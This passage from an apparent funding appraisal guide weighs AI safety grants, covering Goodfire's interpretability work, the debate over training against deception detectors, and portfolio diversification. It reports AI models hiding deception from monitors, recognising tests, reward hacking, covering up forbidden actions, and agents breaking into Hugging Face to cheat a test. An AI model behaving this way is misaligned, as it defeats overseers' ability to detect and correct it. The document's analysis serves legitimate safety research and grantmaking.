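| Safety value in life-years | 2,560,000 | 24,000 | 64 |
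| Medical value in life-years | 572,000 | 32,000 | 1,060 |
| Total before any harm from capability gains | 3,132,000 | 56,000 | 1,124 |

If the same $150 million gave another safety agenda a 1% chance of the same payoff, that chance would be worth 3.2 million life-years. On the supporter's figures, the connectome project is worth almost as much, because its medical benefits make up most of its shortfall in safety value. On the middle figures, the other agenda is worth 57 times as much as the connectome project.

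The medical benefits can therefore decide between the two agendas only if they are close on safety. In the middle column, those benefits make up for a difference of 0.01 percentage points in *p*. Even the supporter's medical estimate makes up for only 0.18 percentage points. Replacing 32,000 life-years with the more cautious estimate of 9,000 wouldn't change the choice.

Timing matters most to people who are optimistic about the science. Someone who accepts the supporter's other figures but gives the maps a 10% chance of arriving in time gets a total of 1.2 million, well below the alternative. For someone who uses the middle column's figures, the science is the bigger obstacle, because the total would be only 272,000 even if the maps were certain to arrive in time.

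For the sceptic, almost all of the project's value is medical, and $140,000 per healthy life-year is expensive. A medical funder who accepts the middle column's estimates might still be interested, at $4,700 per healthy life-year.

Multiplying a long list of guesses can make *p* too low. The steps aren't independent, since a breakthrough in understanding social circuits would also make a useful training method more likely. The supporter could fairly ask the sceptic to estimate *p* directly and explain any large difference from the multiplied figure. Capability gains, however, could lower the total. If each day by which AI arrives sooner raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss is 320,000 life-years per day. Speeding AI up by less than two and a half hours would then cancel the middle column's medical benefit.

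A funder could test the weakest steps for much less than $150 million. Researchers already have a complete map of an adult fly's brain, so a grant of about $300,000 could pay a team to derive a reward function from one of its circuits and test whether it makes a simulated agent behave more safely. Another team could train language models on existing brain scans and compare the results with those from ordinary human feedback. Failure with a fly wouldn't rule out learning something useful from a vole's brain, but success would be a good reason to raise the values in the second and third rows of the table. Both tests could produce results within a year or so, before the connectome project finishes mapping its first mouse brain.

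## Worked appraisal: interpretability as a tool for medicine and science

The connectome project would take years to give safety researchers anything to test. Interpretability researchers already have working tools, and AI companies use them to inspect models before release. Biologists can use the same tools to find out what a scientific model has learned.

The safety aim of interpretability is to find problems that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal, such as deception or a hidden goal. A model with a hidden goal might pass every test, especially if it could tell when it was being tested. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared interpretability to recovering readable source code from a finished program (quoted by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). They hoped it would explain known safety problems, identify new ones,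 and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

Two of the main tools are probes and sparse autoencoders. To train a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for, such as whether a statement is false. They can train a sparse autoencoder without deciding this, but they then have to work out what each of its features responds to.

Neither tool requires the network to process language. If a network can tell sick people from healthy ones, it must be using some pattern in their data, possibly one doctors don't know about.

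### The Alzheimer's study

Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for biology, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on human DNA. The training data included methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Some of the data came from cell-free DNA, short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire then studied how Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease and published the results in January 2026 as *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

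Prima Mente first trained an Alzheimer's classifier on top of Pleiades, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. The samples contained more than 30 billion DNA fragments, so the team used only those from parts of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types.

Goodfire trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately recovered a DNA fragment's methylation and length, but were less good at recovering where in the genome it came from. The results showed which information was available to the classifier, but not which of it the classifier used.

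Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and measured how much each feature influenced the classifier's predictions. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated closely with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

The length of a DNA fragment has biological meaning. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, and the piece around one spool, plus the short stretch linking it to the next, is about 167 base pairs long. Pleiades represented lengths near 167 differently from other lengths. Cancer researchers had already linked unusually short fragments to disease.

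Finally, Goodfire checked whether fragment length would work without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. With only 81 people, some of these would match the diagnoses by luck. The team therefore repeated the selection on 100 resampled versions of the data and kept the 11 measures that it picked at least 90 times. A logistic regression, which gives each measure a weight and adds them up, turned these into a single score. Goodfire tested it on 25 people from a separate group, the OPTIMA cohort, and did the same for classifiers based on other signals:

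| What the classifier used | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

### Reading the result

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is an easier way to think of it. If someone picks one patient and one healthy person at random, the AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives the patient the higher score:

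AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Random guessing scores an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Suppose the 25 people were 12 patients and 13 healthy people, which makes 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person. A score of 0.78 means the classifier ranked about 122 of those pairs correctly. If one patient moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, 13 pairs would flip and the AUROC would drop by 0.08.

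That is why the intervals are so wide. The classifier's true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95, which would be excellent. The comparison with methylation is also uncertain. If the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, the 95% range for the gap between them would run from about −0.09 to 0.55, so methylation might even be the better signal. Goodfire tested both on the same people, which probably narrows the range, but the errors would have to be fairly strongly correlated for it to exclude zero.

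Intervals like these shrink roughly with the square root of the number of people tested. Goodfire would need to test about 380 people instead of 25 to estimate the AUROC to within 0.05.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease, and a larger sample wouldn't settle the question. The OPTIMA samples reduce this risk somewhat because they came from a different group with different diagnostic methods.

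Goodfire's final classifier scored 0.51 when it was also tested on people with and without Parkinson's disease. The company takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, which would help doctors tell the two diseases apart. But a classifier that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would probably fail on Parkinson's too. A better test would mix Alzheimer's patients and Parkinson's patients from the same clinics.

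When Goodfire published the study, it said that validation in larger cohorts was under way. Prima Mente also has a clinical study, SANDBOX, at 15 sites in Britain, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. SANDBOX uses Pleiades to help classify patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease, so a good result would be evidence for that large model and only indirectly for the classifier with 11 measures.

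### What the finding adds

Even if fragment length holds up as a marker for Alzheimer's, interpretability deserves only part of the credit, because someone who knew the cancer research could have tested it with ordinary statistics. Goodfire describes its contribution as helping researchers choose which hypothesis to test first, which seems fair. The benefit is then the time saved, which may be anywhere from a few months to many years.

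Patients also have alternatives to a DNA test. American regulators cleared the first blood test for diagnosing Alzheimer's in May 2025 and had cleared four by September 2026, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). The first measures two proteins linked to the disease and is much less invasive than a spinal tap. To be useful, a DNA test now has to either find cases that the protein tests miss or cost less.

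Prima Mente has some evidence that the two kinds of test work well together. GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89% success rate at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, which rose to 97% when the company added protein measurements. But a hospital that already uses a protein test can't tell from these figures how much Pleiades would add.

### Chess and genomes

An earlier case involves AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. According to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026), Tom McGrath, who later co-founded Goodfire, helped write a paper describing how new chess concepts were extracted from AlphaZero and taught to a grandmaster. Chess is a good place to try this because the feedback is quick. If players choose better moves after learning a concept, they have learned something real, and showing this doesn't require a clinical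 trial. The work also suggests that people can sometimes understand the concepts a superhuman model uses, which is encouraging for safety.

The Arc Institute built Evo 2, a model of DNA from across the living world. Goodfire broke the model's activity down into features and found the tree of life in its internal geometry. The work appeared in *Nature*, according to Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*. Biologists already knew the tree of life, so this is better evidence that the tools find real structure than that they lead to discoveries. Goodfire itself calls the Alzheimer's result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

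The side benefit with the most data behind it may come from Goodfire's project with the Mayo Clinic, which used a DNA model to predict which genetic variants cause disease. Goodfire released predictions for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public database, and reports that its method equals or beats the best alternatives across 839,000 of them. That claim comes from the company's marketing, but outsiders can check the predictions as clinicians classify variants that were previously uncertain.

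### Whether this needs philanthropy

Investors have already put a lot of money into this. Goodfire raised $50 million within a year of its founding, from investors including Anthropic, according to *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That round alone matches what the connectome project would cost over five years. Goodfire lists the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute and Microsoft among its partners, and offers its platform to companies that want to improve their models or learn from them.

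A company that owns a biological model can therefore hire Goodfire to study it. A direct funding comparison would favour leaving such work to customers, since a safety grant would mostly replace their money. That would still leave funding gaps, because a company that sells interpretability tools has little reason to pay for an independent study that might show its best-known result was luck. Customers also won't pay much to study models that nobody expects to profit from. But an independent trial of an Alzheimer's test is ordinary medical research, and a medical funder is better placed to judge it than a safety funder.

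Goodfire's business also affects how much safety work a grant to it would produce. The multitask model predicts that Goodfire's staff will drift towards whatever customers reward, and some customers do want safety work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal, which could mean more useful to the world or worth more to shareholders. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz invites readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives.

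In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models from inside the company. Goodfire's job is to monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work", though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a funder shouldn't count it as an independent check or assume that OpenAI needs a charity to pay for it.

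### The dispute over training

Most safety researchers want to use interpretability to examine a model after training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), McGrath proposed using it during training as well. A model learns many things from its training data that its developers didn't intend, and at present they discover these by testing the model afterwards. McGrath wants to see what a model is learning during training and keep only what its developers want it to learn.

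Critics call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". If a detector finds signs of deception inside a model and developers train the model until the signs disappear, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now deceive them in a way the detector can't see. The detector finds nothing in either case, so developers can no longer use it to tell which happened.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that nobody objects to training on a model's behaviour. A model's internals might reveal things that its behaviour can't, such as whether the model did the right thing only because it was being watched. He also doubts that training on internals would sacrifice much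 of an independent check yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector for AI.

One commenter replied that there is a good reason to treat internals differently. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and those who train on both can still check its internals. If they train on the internals too, they have no deeper level to check.

McGrath's possible answer is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10% of models would be deceptive, a detector catches 90% of those without false alarms, and developers never release a model that it flags. Suppose also that training against the detector removes the deception from half of the deceptive models and teaches the other half to hide it from the detector.

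| How developers use interpretability | Deceptive models before testing | Deceptive models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Only for testing | 10% | 1.1% |
| Training and testing with the same detector | 5% | 5% |
| Testing with a second detector that still catches 90% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Testing with a second detector that now catches only 10% | 5% | 4.5% |

Training against a detector makes deception rarer in every case, but in this example released models are safer only if the second detector still catches at least 79% of the deceptive models that remain. The main question is therefore whether a model that learns to evade one tool also becomes harder to read with other tools.

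Limited evidence comes from Goodfire, which trained a language model to make fewer false statements, using a detector that read a model's internals. The detector could still spot false statements afterwards, but a habit of making things up is probably easier to remove than a hidden goal. McGrath says all the potential solutions are "currently hypothetical" and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model. He also points out that the most successful tools share an assumption about how networks store information, which limits how independent they can be of one another.

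Nanda mainly argues that people should find out which interpretability techniques still work after training, since some may survive training that breaks others. The best reply comes from a critic who expects AI companies, in the meantime, to adopt any technique that improves their products unless someone has already shown that it makes models hide things. Nanda answers that this would be easy to show, and that if Goodfire didn't do it, he would probably give the project to a junior researcher.

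Nanda also thought companies were unlikely to use these methods on leading models soon, because changing their training systems would be "a massive pain". Another commenter estimated that one version would take them a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that it would be only "fairly annoying". He doubted that leading AI companies would pay Goodfire much for the methods, since they could rediscover the work themselves, probably for less than $25 million. OpenAI's later interest in buying Goodfire makes AI companies look like more serious customers than he expected, though it doesn't show how much any one method is worth.

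A funder can accept Nanda's argument for doing the research and still worry about who does it. A team that sells a training method shouldn't be the only one testing whether that method trains models to evade detection.

The methods will probably also make models more capable. McGrath hopes they will let models learn from fewer examples, and expects a "dramatically better return to scale". Ai2, an American AI research institute, describes how Goodfire used the institute's open training data to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual examples, then tested fixes that kept the model's other improvements. Any AI company would want to do this, and it is a more direct route to better models than the one from Anthropic's interpretability research to H3 and Hyena.

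### Safety results by late 2026

Interpretability teams at two leading AI companies now put less emphasis on the original plan to reverse-engineer whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates more on work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

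This is partly because the need has become more urgent. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

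In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in ordinary English and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions showed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't mentioned it. The team confirmed the cases with other methods. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which could make the other test results less trustworthy. In a separate test, AI agents with the tool were better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

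Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they reward hack, or cheat to get a high score. Goodfire's researchers trained probes to detect this signal while a model is running. The subject is timely because hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July to work out how to cheat on a test.

Simpler tools are still hard to beat at some tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a model's individual neurons to detect harmful text. This worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were more useful for finding hidden behaviours in models altered by extra training. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for removing dangerous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

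Nobody knows how well any of these tools would find a hidden goal that arose by accident in a very capable model. In most tests, researchers plant the problem themselves, so they know what there is to find. Experts disagree about the wider prospects. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in a 26,000-word post that neural networks may be much easier to understand than researchers had thought. His example was a neuron in an old image classifier that responded to both cars and cats. This seemed arbitrary until he noticed that the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both. Some researchers were thrilled by the post. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside. Chris Potts of Stanford thought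 the post was little more than a hunch.

### The appraisal

A foundation with $1 million could pay for a larger trial of the Alzheimer's classifier, or for an independent team to test whether tools for finding hidden goals still work after developers have trained models against them. The safety payoff is the same as in the connectome appraisal, a cut of one-tenth of a percentage point in the chance of extinction. The assumed medical benefit of a better test is about one extra week of healthy life for each of a million people. The percentages are guesses.

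| | Larger trial of the Alzheimer's classifier | Independent tests of tools for finding hidden goals |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if everything goes well | 20,000 life-years | 320 million life-years |
| Chance that the method works | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that it adds to existing methods | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that doctors or AI companies act on it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the grant makes the difference | 10% | 0.3% |
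| Expected value before any harm | 60 life-years | 9,600 life-years |
| Who else might pay | Prima Mente, Goodfire, medical funders | AI companies, though not for a fully independent test |
| Likely capability gain | Very small | Small, unless the team improves the training methods |
| What would count as failure | An AUROC near 0.5 in several hundred new people | The team can't tell models that have stopped misbehaving from models that hide it |

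On these figures, the safety tests are worth 160 times as much as the medical trial. Adding the whole medical benefit to the safety grant would raise its value by less than 1%, so the side benefit could matter only when choosing between grants of almost equal value.

The trial costs nearly $17,000 per healthy life-year, compared with $4,700 in the middle estimate for the connectome. Its cost is higher mainly because companies may well run the trial without the grant. If the foundation learned that nobody else would run it, the cost would fall to about $1,700 and the trial would look like a good medical grant. A medical funder could find out by asking Goodfire what happened to the validation it said was under way.

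The value of the safety grant depends just as much on what others are doing. The alternative safety agenda in the connectome appraisal was worth about 21,000 life-years per $1 million, more than twice as much as these tests. The tests would match it if the grant had about a 0.7% chance of making the difference, instead of 0.3%. That seems possible for work that companies have little reason to fund, but the chance would probably be below 0.3% for a grant that just added $1 million to Goodfire's or Anthropic's research budget.

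If speeding up AI progress by one day means losing 320,000 life-years, as in the connectome example, speeding it up by 43 minutes would cancel the safety grant's value. The foundation should therefore pay the team to test existing training methods, and agree beforehand on who sees any improvements the team discovers.

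## Combining agendas in a portfolio and sharing costs between budgets

A foundation considering a safety grant will usually be funding others too, so how much the grant adds depends partly on the rest of the foundation's *portfolio*, meaning all of its grants. An agenda that ranks below another in a direct comparison may still be worth including, and a strong agenda may add little if the foundation already funds something similar.

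### Reasons to spread money

One reason to combine agendas is diminishing returns. Once the best teams in a field have enough money, the next grant goes to a weaker team. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* applies this to whole causes. A funder that puts everything into one cause eventually pays for weak projects there while strong ones elsewhere go unfunded. This matters mainly to large funders. A foundation with $1 million is unlikely to run out of good projects, and Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to stay within one area.

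Uncertainty about which agenda will work is a weaker reason to split money between agendas than it sounds. Suppose a risk-neutral funder's best guess is that one agenda has a 3% chance of a safety payoff per $1 million and another has a 2% chance. If those chances stay the same however much the funder spends, it should give everything to the first, even if it has little confidence in either guess. Uncertainty becomes a reason to split the money if the funder can learn from early results, or if a second success would be worth less than the first.

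Splitting money between agendas can be worth a lot if the funder learns which one is best. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and five agendas to choose from. One will produce 100 points per $1 million and the other four will produce 10, but the foundation doesn't know which is which. If it puts all the money into one agenda at random, it gets 280 points on average. If it gives each agenda $1 million and can identify the best one from the results, it can put the remaining $5 million there and get 640 points in total. If the results don't help it choose, it still averages 280. Early results from safety agendas are seldom so clear, and a connectome project might not produce any useful evidence for years, so the real gain would be smaller.

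### The consolation prize

A risk-neutral funder gives a side benefit no extra weight when the safety project fails. It values a treatment at 10 points whether or not the project succeeds, so in the two-agenda example it prefers the pure theory, at 30 points, to the brain map, at 26.

A funder that badly wants to avoid achieving nothing will see the same two agendas differently, since the theory has a 97% chance of producing nothing and the brain map only a 39% chance. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) explains that in expected utility theory, aversion to risk and a taste for diversification both come from a concave utility function. Such a function gives each extra unit of good less weight than the one before. With square roots as the utility function, the scores are:

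Theory: 0.03 × √1,000 ≈ 0.95

Brain map: 0.012 × √1,010 + 0.008 × √1,000 + 0.588 × √10 ≈ 2.49

The brain map now scores more than twice as high as the theory. Three-quarters of its score comes from cases where the safety aim fails but the side benefits still occur.

That result depends on judging one grant at a time. If a foundation funds 100 theory projects whose chances of success are independent, the chance that all of them fail is about 5%. A large funder can therefore avoid most of the risk of achieving nothing without requiring a side benefit from every grant. EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, takes roughly this view in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It expects most of the new fund's grants to achieve little or nothing, and an occasional big success to make up for the rest.

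### Should a funder fear achieving nothing?

It isn't obviously irrational for a funder to accept less expected value in return for a more certain payoff. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that a person can satisfy the standard axioms of choice under risk and still be as cautious about lives as they like, even if they think every life saved matters equally. The paper also describes an awkward consequence of always maximising expected value: a minuscule chance of an astronomical payoff can outweigh any ordinary good. Some arguments for AI safety grants come close to this, so a funder might reasonably want to limit how much such chances count.

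Others think philanthropists have less reason for this kind of caution. Investors diversify partly because they can go bankrupt, and Coefficient Giving notes that nothing equivalent happens to a philanthropist whose grants fail. Snowden (2015) argues in *Does risk aversion give an agent … a good reason to donate to multiple charities?* that risk aversion is unjustified when preferences are altruistic, and that someone making a single donation should therefore choose one charity.

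Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) raise a more specific objection in *On the desire to make a difference*. They distinguish wanting the world to be better from wanting to have made a difference oneself. Someone who wants the latter and is risk-averse about it can violate stochastic dominance, the rule against choosing an option when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

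In an invented example, a coin toss decides whether the world will be worth 0 or 10. A safe grant adds 5 either way, so the world ends up at 5 or 15. A risky grant adds 16 to the bad world and nothing to the good one, for a result of 16 or 10. The risky grant has a better best case and a better worst case. But a funder that scores grants by the average square root of its own contribution gives the safe grant 2.24 and the risky one 2, so it picks the safe one.

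Greaves and colleagues also show that such preferences can be collectively self-defeating. Suppose 1,000 donors can each either save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose the certain option because they want to be sure of making a difference, they save 1,000 people. If they all gamble, and the outcomes are independent, they save 2,000 on average and have about a 97% chance of saving at least 1,000.

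A funder could instead be averse to the world going badly, which Hilary Greaves told 80,000 Hours is closer to what people normally mean by risk aversion. She said that someone who wants to be certain of making a difference shouldn't work on extinction risk, because one person's contribution has a minuscule chance of changing the outcome. Aversion to bad outcomes for the world gives no special weight to spillover value when the safety work fails. But according to *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction*, risk-averse ways of deciding sometimes favour bringing human extinction forward, since a long future might be miserable.

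The best argument for caution is probably that a foundation with nothing to show after ten years may lose its donors and staff, and a government fund may lose its budget. These risks are real, but they belong in the estimate of what the whole portfolio will achieve. A few visibly useful grants might be enough to avoid them.

### Agendas that fail together

The 5% figure for 100 theory projects assumed that their outcomes were independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this assumption matters. Suppose ten safety techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and disaster follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the techniques all fail in the same conditions, it is 10%, the same as with one technique.

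The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a foundation chooses a second agenda. Suppose the first has a 10% chance of success and one success is enough to solve the problem. In the second row of the table, both agendas rely on an idea that has a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, each agenda has an independent 50% chance of working.

| Second agenda | Its own chance of success | Chance that at least one succeeds |
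|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and fails in exactly the same cases as the first | 10% | 10% |
| Relies on the same idea as the first | 10% | 15% |
| Unrelated to the first | 10% | 19% |
| Unrelated, but less promising | 6% | 15.4% |

An unrelated agenda with a 6% chance of success is a slightly better addition to the portfolio than a related one with a 10% chance. This holds even for a risk-neutral funder, because a second solution to a solved problem is worth little. If each success were worth the same whether or not the other agenda succeeded, correlation wouldn't affect the expected value. If safety needed both agendas to work, correlation would help, because the chance that both succeed is 5% for the pair relying on the same idea and only 1% for the unrelated pair with a 10% chance each.

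Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as AI systems that pretend to be aligned. RLHF shares five of these weaknesses with two other cheap methods, using AI feedback in place of human ratings and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. A funder that backed all three would have diversified very little. Debate and representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, share only one clear weakness. Both could fail if a model behaves well in training and differently elsewhere.

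These judgements are rough, as the two researchers say. Their summary table rates iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. Agendas that use very different techniques can also share a weakness. A connectome and a ten-year programme of pure theory will probably both be too late if the important decisions about advanced AI come in 2027.

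### When a side benefit is a hedge

In finance, a hedge pays off when the rest of the portfolio loses value. A side benefit can hedge a safety agenda only if it keeps its value when the safety work fails. The table compares two side benefits in that case, again with invented numbers.

| What happens after the safety work fails | Chance | Alzheimer's dataset | System for detecting new diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
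| AI advances slowly and does little harm | 50% | 9 | 4 |
| Very capable AI arrives soon and is safe anyway | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| Someone uses AI to start a pandemic, but most people survive | 10% | 2 | 24 |
| AI causes human extinction | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 5 | 5 |

A risk-neutral funder has no reason to prefer either the dataset or the detection system. But 90% of the dataset's value comes from the world in which AI was never very dangerous, so it mainly hedges against the possibility that the foundation overestimated the danger. The detection system is most valuable when things go badly wrong, which makes it a much better hedge for a funder averse to disaster. Neither is any use after extinction, so if one safety agenda's failure would lead to extinction, only the success of another could make up for it.

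### Sharing the cost between two budgets

A side benefit can also bring in someone else's money. Suppose a $10 million project would produce 200 units of safety and 60 units of health. For $1 million, a safety funder could get 30 units of safety elsewhere and a health funder could get 8 units of health. The project offers 20 and 6 per $1 million, so neither would pay for it alone. If safety pays $5.5 million and health pays $4.5 million, both do better than their alternatives:

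| Budget | Best alternative, units per $1 million | Project if this budget pays for everything | Project at the agreed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30 | 20 | 36.4 |
| Health | 8 | 6 | 13.3 |

The safety budget should pay no more than 200 ÷ 30, or about $6.7 million, and the health budget no more than 60 ÷ 8, or $7.5 million. Together these limits exceed the $10 million cost, so the two budgets can split it without leaving either worse off, as long as safety pays between $2.5 million and $6.7 million.

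However, a funder with a single budget who valued a unit of health and a unit of safety equally would reject the project, because it yields 26 units per $1 million and spending everything on safety would yield 30. Both answers are correct, because they compare the project with different alternatives. If the health money has to stay in health, the two budgets would otherwise buy 165 units of safety and 36 of health, which is clearly worse than the project. If the money can move, $10 million buys 300 units of safety, which on equal weights is better than the project's combined total of 260 units of safety and health.

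A funder with a single budget would accept the project if it valued a unit of health at between about 1.7 and 10 units of safety. Below that range it would put everything into safety, and above it everything into health. A funder that shares costs therefore still has to decide how much health is worth, but cost-sharing lets two funders do something useful together when they disagree on that value or when rules stop them from moving money.

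The deal also depends on the estimate of 60 units of health benefit. If the health funder contributes $4.5 million, it needs at least 36 units to match its alternative. If the usual deductions for delay, failure and duplicated work reduce the estimate to less than about 27 units, no split of the cost will satisfy both funders.

Each funder has a reason to understate how much it would pay. Suppose the health funder would have paid $7 million if the safety funder had offered only $3 million. At the agreed split, $2.5 million of the safety money then frees up health money for other health projects. That $2.5 million buys about 20 units of health instead of 75 units of safety. Jaag (2026), in *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy*, studies a similar problem in public services. A gift to one service gives the authority more money overall, and the authority may spend the difference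 on other services. Governments sometimes write rules against this, but a safety funder can start by asking what the health funder would do without the safety money. Each funder will also want grant terms that protect its own aim.

### Worldview diversification

Some funders deliberately keep separate budgets. Coefficient Giving currently divides its money between four broad sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it, an approach it calls *worldview diversification*. One favours measurable improvements in health and income, often for the world's poorest people. Another concentrates on preventing global catastrophes, a third emphasises scientific and technological progress, and the fourth gives weight to animals.

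Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews partly because of diminishing returns and learning, but it finds a philosophical argument most compelling. It thinks there may be no common scale for comparing, say, preventing animal suffering with protecting the long-term future, so it funds each worldview largely according to how credible that worldview seems, instead of ranking every grant by one measure. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and at most about a third of that went to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

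The page includes two arguments against dividing money between worldviews. Doing so dilutes the money's effect if one worldview's opportunities are far better than the rest, and a philanthropist can take the risk of acting on a best guess. Coefficient Giving concedes that its approach will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard" and that the idea that some values can't be compared is controversial.

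A critic could add that funders compare causes even when they don't name an exchange rate. A foundation that puts $4.5 million into health when it could have put it into safety has chosen between them. Snowden's argument for choosing one charity also counts against dividing money merely to be safe. But a single scale for comparing causes can be wrong. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a post about a very large gift to a charity evaluator, relays the worry that when one funder with one mindset controls most of the money, a mistake in its method can spread through the whole system.

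If a foundation already has a health budget, a safety budget that also counts health benefits will give them more weight than the foundation intended. The safety team should count only safety, and ask the health team whether it wants to pay for the health benefits. The philosophical argument for separate budgets does not apply to dividing money among safety agendas, because disagreements about whether debate or interpretability will work are mostly about facts. The case for funding both rests on diminishing returns, learning and different causes of failure.

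### What funders ask for

The Alignment Project has the clearest published criteria. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. Applicants had to meet all of them. None covers benefits outside safety or whether the work could make AI more capable. The guidance does mention "potential risks", but as part of judging feasibility. The criteria would not have ruled out the Stanford optimiser project, which may also make training faster. Each partner in the fund could add its own scoring, so some may have considered capability gains.

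UK AISI was open to projects with side benefits. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it told applicants that they could aim their results at a sector such as health, and that they could use money from other funders if they declared it. It also said it had no preference between immediate and long-term effects.

The fund spread £27 million across 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, in fields ranging from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai think this approach shares unusually few weaknesses with current methods but would probably reduce performance too much for companies to adopt it, so they suggest public funding. OpenAI gave a related reason for contributing to the fund.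 It wants outsiders to do "uncorrelated work" that would matter if today's dominant methods don't scale as expected.

UK AISI has less chance to learn from this first round than it planned. When it announced the grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. It later said on its *The Alignment Project* website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

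Coefficient Giving has also spread its safety money across many agendas. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025), published under its old name, Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. The areas reflect worries that near-human-level AI agents might develop goals their developers didn't intend and that today's safety techniques might stop working on far more capable systems. The call itself doesn't offer credit for side benefits or set a test for capability gains, though it leaves the detailed requirements for each area to a separate page.

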